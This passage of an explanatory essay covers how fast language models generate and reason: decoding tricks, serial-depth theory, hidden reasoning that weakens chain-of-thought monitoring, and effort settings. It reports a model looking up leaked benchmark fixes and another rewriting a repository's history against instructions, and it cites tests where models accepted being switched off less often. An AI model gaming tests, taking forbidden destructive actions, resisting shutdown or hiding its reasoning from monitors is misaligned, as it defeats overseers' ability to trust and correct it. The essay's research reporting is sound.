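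If the software accepts each token with probability α and the small model drafts γ tokens at a time, a round produces on average

V = (1 − α^γ)/(1 − α)

tokens. With α = 0.8 and γ = 4, V is about 2.95. Suppose a pass takes the large model 10 milliseconds and the small one 1 millisecond. A round then takes 14 milliseconds, or about 4.7 per token, so output is a little over twice as fast. The price is extra arithmetic, some of it on drafts that the software throws away. This matters little when the processors are waiting for memory anyway, but it matters more in large batches. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erdil's model gives 71 tokens per second with speculative decoding and 35 without it, at 12% higher cost per token.

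Xiaomi's system drafts a whole block of tokens in one pass, and in coding tasks the large model accepts 6.3 of them on average. To produce 1,000 tokens per second, the system needs about 159 rounds of drafting and checking per second, or one every 6.3 milliseconds. Each round is about three times as fast as Erdil's 20-millisecond pass and yields about six times as many tokens. Code is fairly predictable, so less predictable text would probably come out more slowly.

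Xiaomi also stores each expert weight in four bits, which leaves less data to fetch. Lower precision can damage a model, but Xiaomi trained this one to tolerate it with little loss of ability. Finally, the software keeps the chips' cores running continuously instead of starting a new program for each operation, which removes many small delays.

*On-chip memory* avoids most of the fetching. Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, each with 44 GB of fast memory beside the processors. The weights stay there, and the tokens move from wafer to wafer as they pass through the layers.

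The drawback is that this kind of memory holds little data. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each would fill 23 wafers, or more than 4,000 of the chip maker Groq's chips, which hold only about 230 MB each. Xiaomi's four-bit version fits on a single server. Each token also occupies only one stage of the chain at a time, so the operator needs to run many streams at once to keep the hardware busy. OpenAI initially offered Sol Ultrafast only to selected customers and said it would expand access as capacity grew.

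Even very fast memory doesn't remove the other delays. A Groq chip has up to 80 TB/s of memory bandwidth, about 24 times as much as an H100. Yet Erdil found that Groq's service was generally only two to three times as fast as the fastest service running on Nvidia chips.

*Diffusion language models*, such as Inception Labs' Mercury 2, start with a block of blanks or random tokens, predict every position at once, and then improve the whole block over several passes. If a diffusion model finishes 100 tokens in 10 passes, it takes 10 serial steps, while an ordinary model that generates one token at a time would take 100.

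The chips still have to process all 100 positions in each of those passes, which in this example means ten times the arithmetic. As with speculative decoding, the extra arithmetic adds little time when the processors would otherwise be idle, but much more in large batches. Diffusion can also reduce quality, because the model can't base its choice of one token on the others it fills in during the same pass. With two blanks for the name of an American city, it might take the first word from "New York" and the second from "Los Angeles". Extra passes fix many of these errors but take time. Mercury 2 was not among the four models that Artificial Analysis ranked highest for intelligence in July 2026. It is also unclear whether so few passes are enough for reasoning that has many dependent steps.

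### Which limits are physical

Most of the delays in today's systems come from engineering choices. Erdil's figure of one microsecond per hop applies to particular chips and communication software. A signal in optical fiber crosses a two-meter rack in about 10 nanoseconds. If a model needed 400 crossings for each token and nothing else took any time, it could produce 250,000 tokens per second.

Real chips can't get close to that, because they also need time to move data and do arithmetic, and they have to shed heat. But speeds well above 1,000 tokens per second seem possible. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern suggests running chips at much higher clock speeds with more aggressive cooling, merging several layers into one wide layer, and using a larger vocabulary so that a whole program fits in a handful of tokens. The last two would reduce the number of serial steps, but developers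 would have to retrain the model, and it might lose some ability.

The speed of light rules out the most extreme designs. In the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every connection in a network its own multiplying circuit. GPT-3.5 would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100, and the engineer estimated that such hardware could run one to two million times faster than a brain. Erdil replied that a chip with 10^15 of these circuits, roughly enough for a brain-sized network, would cover about two square kilometers. Light takes about 3 microseconds to travel one kilometer, which would limit a clock shared by the whole chip to about 300,000 ticks per second.

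The engineer answered that nobody would build it as one chip. Thousands of smaller chips could each keep a fast clock, and signals between them would take more ticks. That solves the clock problem, but as Erdil pointed out, producing a token still requires waiting for the signals to arrive. By this argument, machines could be far faster than today's, but the size of a network limits its speed even with unlimited money.

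Hardware also can't avoid having to run layers and generate tokens in order. Designers can use fewer layers or draft several tokens at once, but some steps will still depend on the results of earlier ones.

Software improvements can still make models faster too, and AI systems have begun to find them. Harris reports that OpenAI used its internal models to optimize the code behind Astra Ultrafast. A model can therefore become faster after release without new hardware.

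### Words per minute and the speed of thought

At three quarters of a word per token, 750 tokens per second is 33,750 words per minute. People speak at around 150 words per minute, so GPT-5.6 Sol can write about 225 times as fast as a person talks. This ratio compares writing speed with talking speed, so it doesn't establish that the model thinks 225 times as fast as a person, or that a minute of its time is equivalent to almost four hours of ours.

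Comparing arithmetic operations gives a very different answer. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* uses an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations per second, while the leading models at the time needed between 10^11 and 10^12 per token. At 750 tokens per second, such a model would do between 8% and 75% as much computation per second as a brain. The estimate for the brain is very uncertain, and nobody knows how much of that computation goes into any particular thought. Still, the same output speed can look 225 times faster than a human or slower than one, depending on what we count.

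Words are a poor unit for comparing how fast people and models think, because people do much of their thinking without words. An engineer may look at a diagram and see the fault before she can say why. A model also does some of its thinking inside each forward pass, but it may need thousands of tokens to reach a conclusion that an expert reaches in one sentence.

Models also differ in how many tokens they need. GPT-6 Astra uses about 70% fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol on equivalent tasks, according to an OpenAI figure relayed by the reseller APIYI. If both models wrote at the same speed, Astra would finish in about 30% of the time, even though a test of tokens per second would show no difference. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also claims better results with fewer output tokens.

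Fewer tokens don't always mean less time, however, and generating text faster doesn't help when a model is stuck in a loop. According to Keverenge, early testers of the GPT-6.2 models complained of unproductive loops and abandoned tasks, and one project reportedly performed worse after days of attempted improvements. OpenAI says it made substantial changes in the last few days before launch, which some of those testers may have missed.

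The time a model takes to produce an answer is more informative. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* includes reasoning time in its definition of "time to first answer token". For whole tasks, total time matters even more. According to Er, a 14-fold increase in output speed made Sol only 5.6 times faster on a set of professional tasks.

Cerebras also timed Sol Ultrafast and Claude Fable 5 on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Sol took 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, with comparable accuracy. If each model answered one question at a time, Sol averaged 16 seconds per question and Fable 5 averaged 113. Sol writes 11 times as fast as Fable 5 but finished only seven times as fast, so it must have written more tokens per question than Fable 5 or spent a larger share of its time on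 something other than writing.

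## Why some problems must be solved step by step

Faster hardware shortens each step of a model's reasoning. Doing all the steps at once would save far more time, and a model already does something like this when it reads a prompt. This is possible for some problems but almost certainly not for others.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to illustrate the difference between problems that can be split up and problems that must be solved step by step. In an easy puzzle, the numbers already on the grid settle many of the blanks independently, so several people could each fill in one at the same time. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on others that are still empty. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra people help much more with the easy ones.

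Sudoku is only an illustration, since a grid has just 81 cells and a big enough team could try different guesses in parallel. The underlying theory covers problems of any size and is mainly about how fast serial depth grows as the problem gets bigger. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

### One chain with a shortcut and one without

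Imagine a million numbered boxes, each containing the number of another box. You start at box 1, keep moving to the box whose number you find inside, and want to know where you will be after 1,024 moves. Working alone, you have to open the boxes one after another.

Although the chain looks serial, a helper at every box makes it faster to follow. Each helper asks the helper at the next box where that box leads, and so learns where two moves lead. In the next round they combine these answers to find where four moves lead, and in the round after that, eight. After ten rounds, every helper knows where 1,024 moves lead.

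Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Rule 110. This is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all change together by a fixed rule. A 0 becomes 1 if its right-hand neighbor is 1. A 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbors are 1. All other cells stay the same. Starting from a single 1, the first rows are:

| Row | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 |
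| 3 | 0 0 1 1 0 1 |
| 4 | 0 1 1 1 1 1 |
| 5 | 1 1 0 0 0 1 |

With one helper per cell, the helpers can update a whole row in one step, but only once the row above is complete, so 1,000 rows take 1,000 steps. They could skip rows if they had a bigger rulebook. A cell's value two rows later depends on five cells, so a rulebook with 2⁵ = 32 entries covers two rows at a time. Covering k rows at a time takes 2^(2k+1) entries, or about two million for ten rows and two trillion for 20. It is often possible to make a computation shallower by making it wider, but the width can grow exponentially.

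### TC0, TC and P

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work grows with the size of the input, n. The class P contains the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Following the boxes and running Rule 110 for n rows are both in P.

The classes TC and TC0 describe what parallel machines can do quickly. They use threshold circuits, which are networks of gates that each compute AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote and can take any number of inputs. For an input of n bits, the number of gates may grow as a fixed power of n, but depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output, is more limited. In TC, depth may grow only as a fixed power of the logarithm of n. For an input of a million bits, log₂ n is about 20, so a circuit whose depth is (log₂ n)² has about 400 levels. In TC0, depth can't grow with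 n, so the same number of levels has to be enough for ten bits and for ten billion.

Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it is in TC and inherently serial if it isn't. The box problem is parallel. Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, so a fast parallel method for it would give a fast parallel method for everything in P. Most complexity theorists believe no such method exists and that TC is therefore smaller than P. Nobody has proved this, so any claim that a particular problem in P is inherently serial depends on that assumption.

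### Why a single forward pass is shallow

Almost all leading language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. Each layer multiplies, adds and compares numbers of limited precision. A threshold circuit can do each of these operations in a fixed number of levels, even when a sum has a million terms. The whole pass therefore has a fixed depth, so a single forward pass can solve only problems in TC0. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a result of this kind in 2023. A longer prompt makes the computation wider but no deeper. If TC is smaller than P, no transformer can predict Rule 110 in one pass for inputs of every length.

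Chain of thought removes this limit, because it feeds the result of each pass back into the first layer for the next pass. The model could write out row 1 of Rule 110, use it to write row 2, and continue. After 10,000 tokens, a model with 100 layers has run up to a million layers in sequence.

In 2024, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved that a fixed-depth transformer writing T tokens of reasoning can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of tokens may grow as a fixed power of the length of the input. These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

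*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures a model's depth as the length of the longest chain of simple operations it can perform between one readable token and the next. Each operation takes at most two inputs, so adding n numbers takes about log₂ n levels, like the rounds of a knockout tournament. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the paper gives upper bounds of 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest.

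Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the number of values that represent each token inside the model, and S the length of the text in tokens. The brackets mean rounding up. With 100 layers, d = 8,192 and about a million tokens of text, the depth is 100 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 8,900. With about a thousand tokens, it is 7,900. Reading a thousand times as much text therefore adds only 13% to the depth, while writing a second token can double it.

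No open model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000 by this measure, and depth has grown slowly. Developers have added serial computation mostly by letting models write more.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues propose that for many important problems, adding parallel computation isn't enough, and progress requires more serial computation. They list four kinds of problem that they believe are inherently serial:

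- predicting cellular automata such as Rule 110
- predicting the motion of many interacting bodies
- making a sequence of decisions in which each affects the next
- answering mathematical questions

The first has the strongest case, because it follows from a proof of P-completeness and the assumption about TC. The case for moving bodies is similar. Idealized billiard balls bouncing off one another and off walls can carry out any computation, so a general method for predicting the balls would also have to predict the result of that computation.

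For mathematics, the argument is closer to an analogy. Solving a word problem takes a network of small calculations, some of which need the results of others. This resembles the circuit value problem, which asks for the output of a given circuit and is P-complete. But a school problem may have only five or ten steps that must be done in order, and a model with 100 layers might complete those in one pass. The theory describes what happens as problems grow without limit, so it doesn't determine the length at which a particular model fails.

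Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about diffusion models, which improve a whole output over many passes. Under the theorem's conditions, these passes don't provide serial depth. If each pass is in TC0, the model can reliably solve only problems in TC0, even with infinitely many passes.

A well-trained diffusion model approaches a fixed target, the correct distribution of outputs. Its error shrinks roughly in proportion to d/T, where d measures the complexity of the output and T is the number of passes. If d stays the same as the problem grows, some fixed number of passes is accurate enough, and if each pass is in TC0, the whole computation is too. Liu and colleagues point to an early diffusion language model that predicted text about as well with 32 passes as with 1,024.

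The theorem doesn't cover outputs whose complexity grows with the problem. A model like Mercury 2 could write out its working in successive blocks of text, each building on the last, which would add serial depth just as an ordinary chain of thought does. Diffusion saves time within a block, but blocks that depend on earlier ones must still be generated in order.

The hypothesis has limits that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their results are about the worst case, and many practical cases may be easy. In the Rule 110 table, for example, the cell on the far right is always 1, so anyone can predict its value a million rows down. An approximate answer may also be good enough, and a parallel method may find one. For problems that seem to lie outside P, such as finding the best of an exponentially large number of combinations, the main obstacle is total work. Many machines can split the combinations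 between them, but there are still too many to check.

A model doesn't have to do every step of an inherently serial problem itself. Writing out 1,000 rows of Rule 110 from a single 1 takes about 500,000 cell values, or 11 minutes of output at one token per cell and 750 tokens per second. A short program on one ordinary processor core could compute them in milliseconds. A model with tools can hand any serial calculation it can specify exactly to a program, so the slow part is the reasoning that needs the model's own judgment at each step.

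### How much models can do without writing anything

Researchers have tested how hard a problem current models can solve without writing out steps, since the theory doesn't settle this. In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gave models fairly easy math problems and made them answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 could solve about half of the problems that would take a typical contestant in a US high-school competition three and a half minutes. The human solving time at which models got about half the problems right had been doubling about every nine months. The human times were rough, because Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate them.

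Other tests put filler tokens, which are irrelevant text, between the question and the answer. Models released before 2024 couldn't make use of them, but many later models, including Opus 4.5, solve substantially more math problems with filler. Filler gives the model extra positions at which to compute in parallel. It doesn't allow more sequential steps, because the text is fixed in advance and can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. This improvement suggests that some of the apparent need for longer thinking is really a need for more parallel computation.

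Newer models are much better than older ones at solving problems without written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that this ability improves as a base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and developers try to reduce it in every generation. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) finds the same relationship.

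According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary, that post estimates that an internal OpenAI model using no visible reasoning can do tasks that take a person 25 minutes (range 15 to 50). This estimate and Greenblatt's figure come from different tests, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a growth rate.

Minutes of human work are a poor measure of serial depth. A contestant may spend most of three minutes on arithmetic and false starts, while a model that has seen thousands of similar problems recognizes the method at once. A model can therefore get much better at answering immediately with hardly any more layers. It may have memorized more intermediate results, or it may try several approaches in parallel within the same pass.

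An answer that needs no written reasoning arrives after a single pass, in a few hundredths of a second. As models improve, more decisions will need no written reasoning, but a long problem with many dependent steps will still need many passes.

### Reasoning in internal vectors

Some designs let a model continue its reasoning without turning it into words. Meta's COCONUT feeds the last layer's output vector, a list of numbers, back into the first layer in place of a token. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most about 17 bits of information. A vector of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold up to 64,000 bits, although a model may use only a small part of that.

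A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs some of its layers several times before it produces each token. Running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as 120 different layers, with half as many weights to store. In a 2025 Google paper, a block of k layers looped L times performed nearly as well as an ordinary model with k × L layers on many reasoning tasks, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026). This suggests such tasks depend more on depth than on the number of weights.

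COCONUT and looped models still have to do their steps in order. A thousand COCONUT steps take a thousand forward passes, just like a thousand tokens. A looped model takes longer on each token because the extra loops run one after another. These designs save time only if the model needs fewer steps overall. If looping doubled the time per token but the model needed 70% fewer tokens, the reduction OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, it would finish in 2 × 0.3 = 60% of the original time.

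The larger change is that people can read less of the reasoning. By Sheffield and colleagues' measure, a thousand COCONUT steps have a thousand times the hidden depth of one pass, because no readable text separates them. In an ordinary model, a long chain of dependent steps has to pass through text that a person or another program can check.

This is why reports about GPT-6 Astra's design caused alarm in September 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses* that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of the model. Greenblatt said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Hashim (2026) in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor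 of two of GPT-4's.

*astra is hard to monitor* notes that Astra is much better than earlier models at working without a chain of thought, but it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from looping. Barlark's summary puts Astra about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend for earlier models on one benchmark, which suggests something other than lower perplexity is helping. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, since those may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4.

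The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka disagrees that looping explains Astra's shorter reasoning. In an essay translated in 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, he argues that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs fewer reasoning tokens. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concludes that Sol is hiding its reasoning. Both explanations could be partly right. Settling the question would require training two models that differ only in whether they loop, and OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison for Astra.

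### Is planning in the real world inherently serial?

A newly deployed AI would have to plan to achieve something difficult, and theory gives some reason to expect that planning takes many dependent steps. The standard mathematical model of planning is the Markov decision process, in which the planner chooses an action at each step, and the action and chance together determine the next situation. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan in such a process is P-complete. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass.

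Settling for a nearly optimal plan doesn't always remove the need to work step by step. Liu and colleagues construct decision processes in which even choosing approximately the best action is inherently serial. They also cite an experiment on controlling a simulated humanoid, in which a network with eight narrow layers did better than one with four layers 16 times as wide.

Working out the current state of a system can also be a serial problem. Keiblinger (2025) argues in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* that a software agent often sees only changes to a system and has to work out its current state from a long history. One test used a list of instructions in which the result of one determines whether the next ones run. As the chains of dependent instructions got longer, the accuracy of transformers fell sharply, while a simple recurrent network, which updates its memory one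 input at a time, could handle much longer chains.

But an agent in the real world can usually check the current state of its environment. After 500 changes to a folder, for example, it can list the files instead of working out the result change by change. The computer has already applied the changes in order, so the agent needs only a tool call.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also show that the difficulty depends on the kind of planning. When every action has a known outcome, as in finding the shortest route on a map, parallel machines can find the best plan very quickly. When the planner can't see the full situation, which is the normal case in business or politics, the problem is believed to be harder than any in P. Total work then becomes an obstacle as well, and no planner, however fast, can expect to always find the best plan.

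Real planners therefore settle for good enough plans, often with far fewer steps. People rarely work out a thousand moves in advance, because something unexpected will happen long before the thousandth. They rely on familiar patterns, break a goal into parts they can plan separately, and revise as they go. A model can do the same, and copies of it can examine rival plans in parallel. The judgments within each plan must still be made in sequence, such as predicting how a supplier would respond to an offer before deciding what to offer the supplier's competitor.

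The theorems don't establish how long that chain is for any real goal. If a plan took 1,000 dependent judgments at 100 tokens each, GPT-5.6 Sol would need 31 minutes to write them at its standard speed and a little over two minutes at its fastest. At the fastest speed, the plan would be ready before most people had noticed that the system was planning.

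## What longer thinking adds

How long a model reasons before it answers depends on its training and on a setting the user chooses. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to do a task. More of it usually improves the answer, but each further improvement tends to take more tokens, and therefore more time, than the last.

### How models learn to reason at length

Developers teach models to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem that software can grade, such as a math question or a programming task with tests. Training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Attempts in which the model checks its work, notices a mistake and tries another method succeed more often, so its chains of thought get longer as training goes on, without anyone having to show it how long to think.

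This process rewards extra length even where it helps only slightly, so developers also penalize each token. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and every thousand tokens subtracts 0.01. Another 10,000 tokens then subtract 0.1, so they are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. With a penalty of 0.001 per thousand tokens, that threshold falls to 1 percentage point. If a model trains with both penalties and its input indicates which one applies, it learns to reason briefly or at length on request.

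*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, learned its settings in roughly this way. Kimi K3 instead lost reward in training when it exceeded a problem's token budget. Qwen3 has a cruder control, in which software interrupts the reasoning when the budget runs out.

Users of commercial models usually see an effort setting with levels such as low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic's developer page *Effort* describes the setting as a signal about behavior, not a strict budget. At low effort, Claude still thinks about difficult problems, but it thinks less and makes fewer tool calls than at higher levels. The same level produces different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so "high" doesn't correspond to a fixed delay.

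### The usual curve

OpenAI's o1 made long reasoning a commercial product in September 2024. OpenAI showed that the model's accuracy on competition math kept rising with more computation per problem. In the same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that extra computation while answering could help a small model more than making it 14 times larger, at least on problems it could already solve some of the time. In early 2025, the s1 project extended a model's reasoning simply by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which raised its accuracy on a set of competition problems from 50% to 57%.

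*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes the pattern as

accuracy ≈ a × log(tokens) + b

Under this rule, every doubling of the tokens adds the same number of percentage points.

Sun and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61.4% of 44 hard software problems from SWE-Bench Pro at low effort and 77.3% at xhigh effort. On the problems it solved at every setting, xhigh cost 4.54 times as much as low, or about 2.18 doublings. If cost is proportional to tokens, each doubling of tokens adds about 7.3 points (15.9 ÷ 2.18). At that rate, the score would reach 100% at about 39 times the low-effort cost, so the gain per doubling must shrink before then.

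In this case, though, reasoning doesn't explain much of the gain. The project files included their own history, which could contain the official fix. Sol read the fix on 15.9% of the problems at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model solved 59.1% at both settings. It still tried to find answers online, on 9.1% of problems at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh. More effort had mostly meant more searching for an existing answer. (Runs that cost over $5 counted as failures, which may hide some real benefit from high effort.)

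The table shows the percentage of problems solved at each setting. AIME is a high-school math competition, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and Terminal-Bench tests agents on long command-line tasks. The last row uses the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro.

| Test and model | Off | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
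| AIME 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |

On AIME, the first bit of reasoning raises Luna's score by 50 points, and the last increase in effort raises it by two. Sol, the larger model, gains almost nothing beyond low effort. On the long agent tasks, Luna is still improving at xhigh. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that difficulty mattered in the same way for 19 open models, whose accuracy leveled off early on school math and much later on AIME and GPQA.

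The gains also level off in newer models. Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 that high effort already gives most of the gain, and that max is slower than xhigh, often for little benefit. Artificial Analysis lists the earlier Fable 5.1 at 43 points at medium effort, 47 at high, 50 at xhigh and 49 at max. On some tasks, more effort brings no measurable gain. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organize scattered information, high effort made GPT-5.6 Terra use 12% more tokens, but its average score fell by 1.0 point, which is within the margin of error.

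### What the extra effort costs in time

An agent set to higher effort reasons for longer and makes more model calls. On the SWE-Bench Pro problems that Sol could solve at every effort setting, it averaged 14.7 calls at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh. Higher effort therefore also increases the time it spends waiting for tools.

Sun and colleagues also estimated the cost of a user's time spent waiting for the model to write, using the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. At xhigh, this came to $3.38 per problem, or about six minutes. The estimate leaves out the time for reading, queueing and running tools.

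Turning reasoning off can be slower still. On tasks that Luna could solve at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. A little reasoning seems to save time here by reducing the number of rounds, as it would in the program repair from the first section.

Much of the extra work at high effort is checking. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort settings, it averaged 6.6 checking steps at the lowest and 12.3 at the highest, so the extra checks didn't change the result. But it's hard to tell in advance which tasks need the effort. When models chose their own effort level from the task description, they did no better overall than when the levels were assigned at random.

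Starting at the lowest level and retrying at the highest only after a failed check worked better than always using the highest level. It raised Sol's success on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. Some of that improvement comes from having a second try. The method also depends on a reliable outside check and on being able to start over, which may not be possible if the first attempt has already changed something in the world.

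### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which models tend to do worse the longer they reason. The nine models tested include Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1. In the simplest task, the model reads a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probability or irrelevant computer code, and has to say how many fruits there are, which is always two.

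With little or no reasoning, the models got nearly all the probability versions right. When Gema and colleagues asked for longer reasoning, Opus 4's accuracy fell to 85–90% on these versions and to about 80% on the versions with code. o3's accuracy was steadier, and it improved on the code versions.

The researchers also let each model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to every question, and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. With five distractions in the prompt, R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. This is the biggest drop they describe in detail, but it is weaker evidence that length causes mistakes, because a model that has already gone wrong may write more as a result.

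Other tasks went wrong in different ways:

- Some trivial questions resembled famous puzzles such as the birthday paradox, and models applied the complicated solution they had memorized. o3 did better when extra distractions made the puzzle harder to recognize.
- In predicting students' grades, Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, as it reasoned for longer, and more to sleep and stress. Showing it a few students with their actual grades largely fixed this.
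- On logic-grid puzzles, the longest answers often tried every possible arrangement and second-guessed earlier deductions. Longer answers were less accurate for Opus 4, o3 and R1 when the models set their own length, but results were mixed when the testers set it.

In one test, models were asked how they felt about being switched off. With longer reasoning, the share of answers that accepted this fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Trends on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy. Longer reasoning also did not reduce accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests, so the harm seems specific to certain tasks and models.

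It is less clear whether later models also get worse when they think for longer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that two open models with 32 billion weights improved on AIME up to a budget of 12,000 tokens and then got worse, but both date from early 2025. Among 2026 models, GLM-5.2 solved 54.5% of the corrected SWE-Bench Pro problems at high effort and 43.2% at max. Sol failed eight Terminal-Bench tasks at xhigh that it had solved at high, and solved five that it had failed. But Sun and colleagues ran each of these tasks only once per setting. When they ran another benchmark four times, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce.

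So 2026 models sometimes do worse at higher effort, but these results don't establish that the higher effort is the cause. They also don't show whether irrelevant details still mislead newer models, because none of the four benchmarks is designed to include any.

Extra work can do damage in individual runs. At maximum effort on a code repository cleanup task, GLM-5.2 rewrote the project's history and removed a commit it had to preserve. It passed the same task at lower effort.

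Training may fix some of this. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes audio models whose accuracy collapsed or fluctuated as they reasoned longer. Once training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, longer reasoning improved scores up to a peak of 77.1%, reached with chains of only 35 to 40 tokens.

### Newer models need less reasoning for the same result

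According to Anthropic's developer page, Claude Fable 5 at lower effort often beats earlier models at xhigh effort. Anthropic also reported at launch that Fable 5, even at medium effort, had the highest score of any frontier model on FrontierCode, a test of difficult programming tasks. *Opus 4.8's "Low" Effort Now Outscores the Old "Max" on Coding Benchmarks* relays a similar result on SWE-Bench Pro, though part of that gain may not come from reasoning if the leaked fixes also affected Anthropic's test.

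The speedups from shorter reasoning and faster output multiply. Suppose a problem takes GPT-5.6 Sol 100,000 tokens of reasoning, or 31 minutes at its standard speed. A successor that needed 70% fewer tokens, as GPT-6 Astra does, and wrote 750 tokens per second would finish in 40 seconds, 46 times faster. Plans based on the 31-minute measurement would therefore soon be badly wrong.

The difference in score between a model that uses more tokens and one that uses fewer varies a lot between tasks. On one family of tasks in *InfoOrgBench*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came within 3.2 points of GPT-6.1 Sol with about a fifth of the tokens. On another, GPT-6.1 Sol used about four times as many tokens as Sonnet and scored 27.1 points higher.

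People also respond to better models by giving them harder work. Anthropic recommends xhigh for agent tasks that last over half an hour and have budgets in the millions of tokens. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Claude Opus 5's output speed as 52.8 tokens per second, at which a single stream takes more than five hours to write a million tokens. Newer models may therefore finish any given task faster, while the longest runs take as long as before.

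### How long the hardest results took

The AI proofs of 2026 give some idea of how long current systems need at the edge of their ability. Several include a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The times below run from the launch of the agents to a complete proof, except in the second row, which covers only the successful session.

| Result | Running time | Agents | What people did |
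|---|---|---|---|
| A 50-year-old conjecture about graphs | about 1 hour | up to 64 | Wrote a detailed prompt |
| A new bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function | 1.5 days | about 60 | Set the goal and encouraged the model |
| Breakdown of smooth solutions to the Euler equations | about 50 hours | nearly 100 | Chose and stated the problem |
| Breakdown of smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations | 88 hours | about 10,000 | Directed groups of agents and shared results between them |
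| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | under 3 days | several | Built the system and reviewed the paper |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, written out in Lean | 11 days | a team | Stated the goal and occasionally commented |

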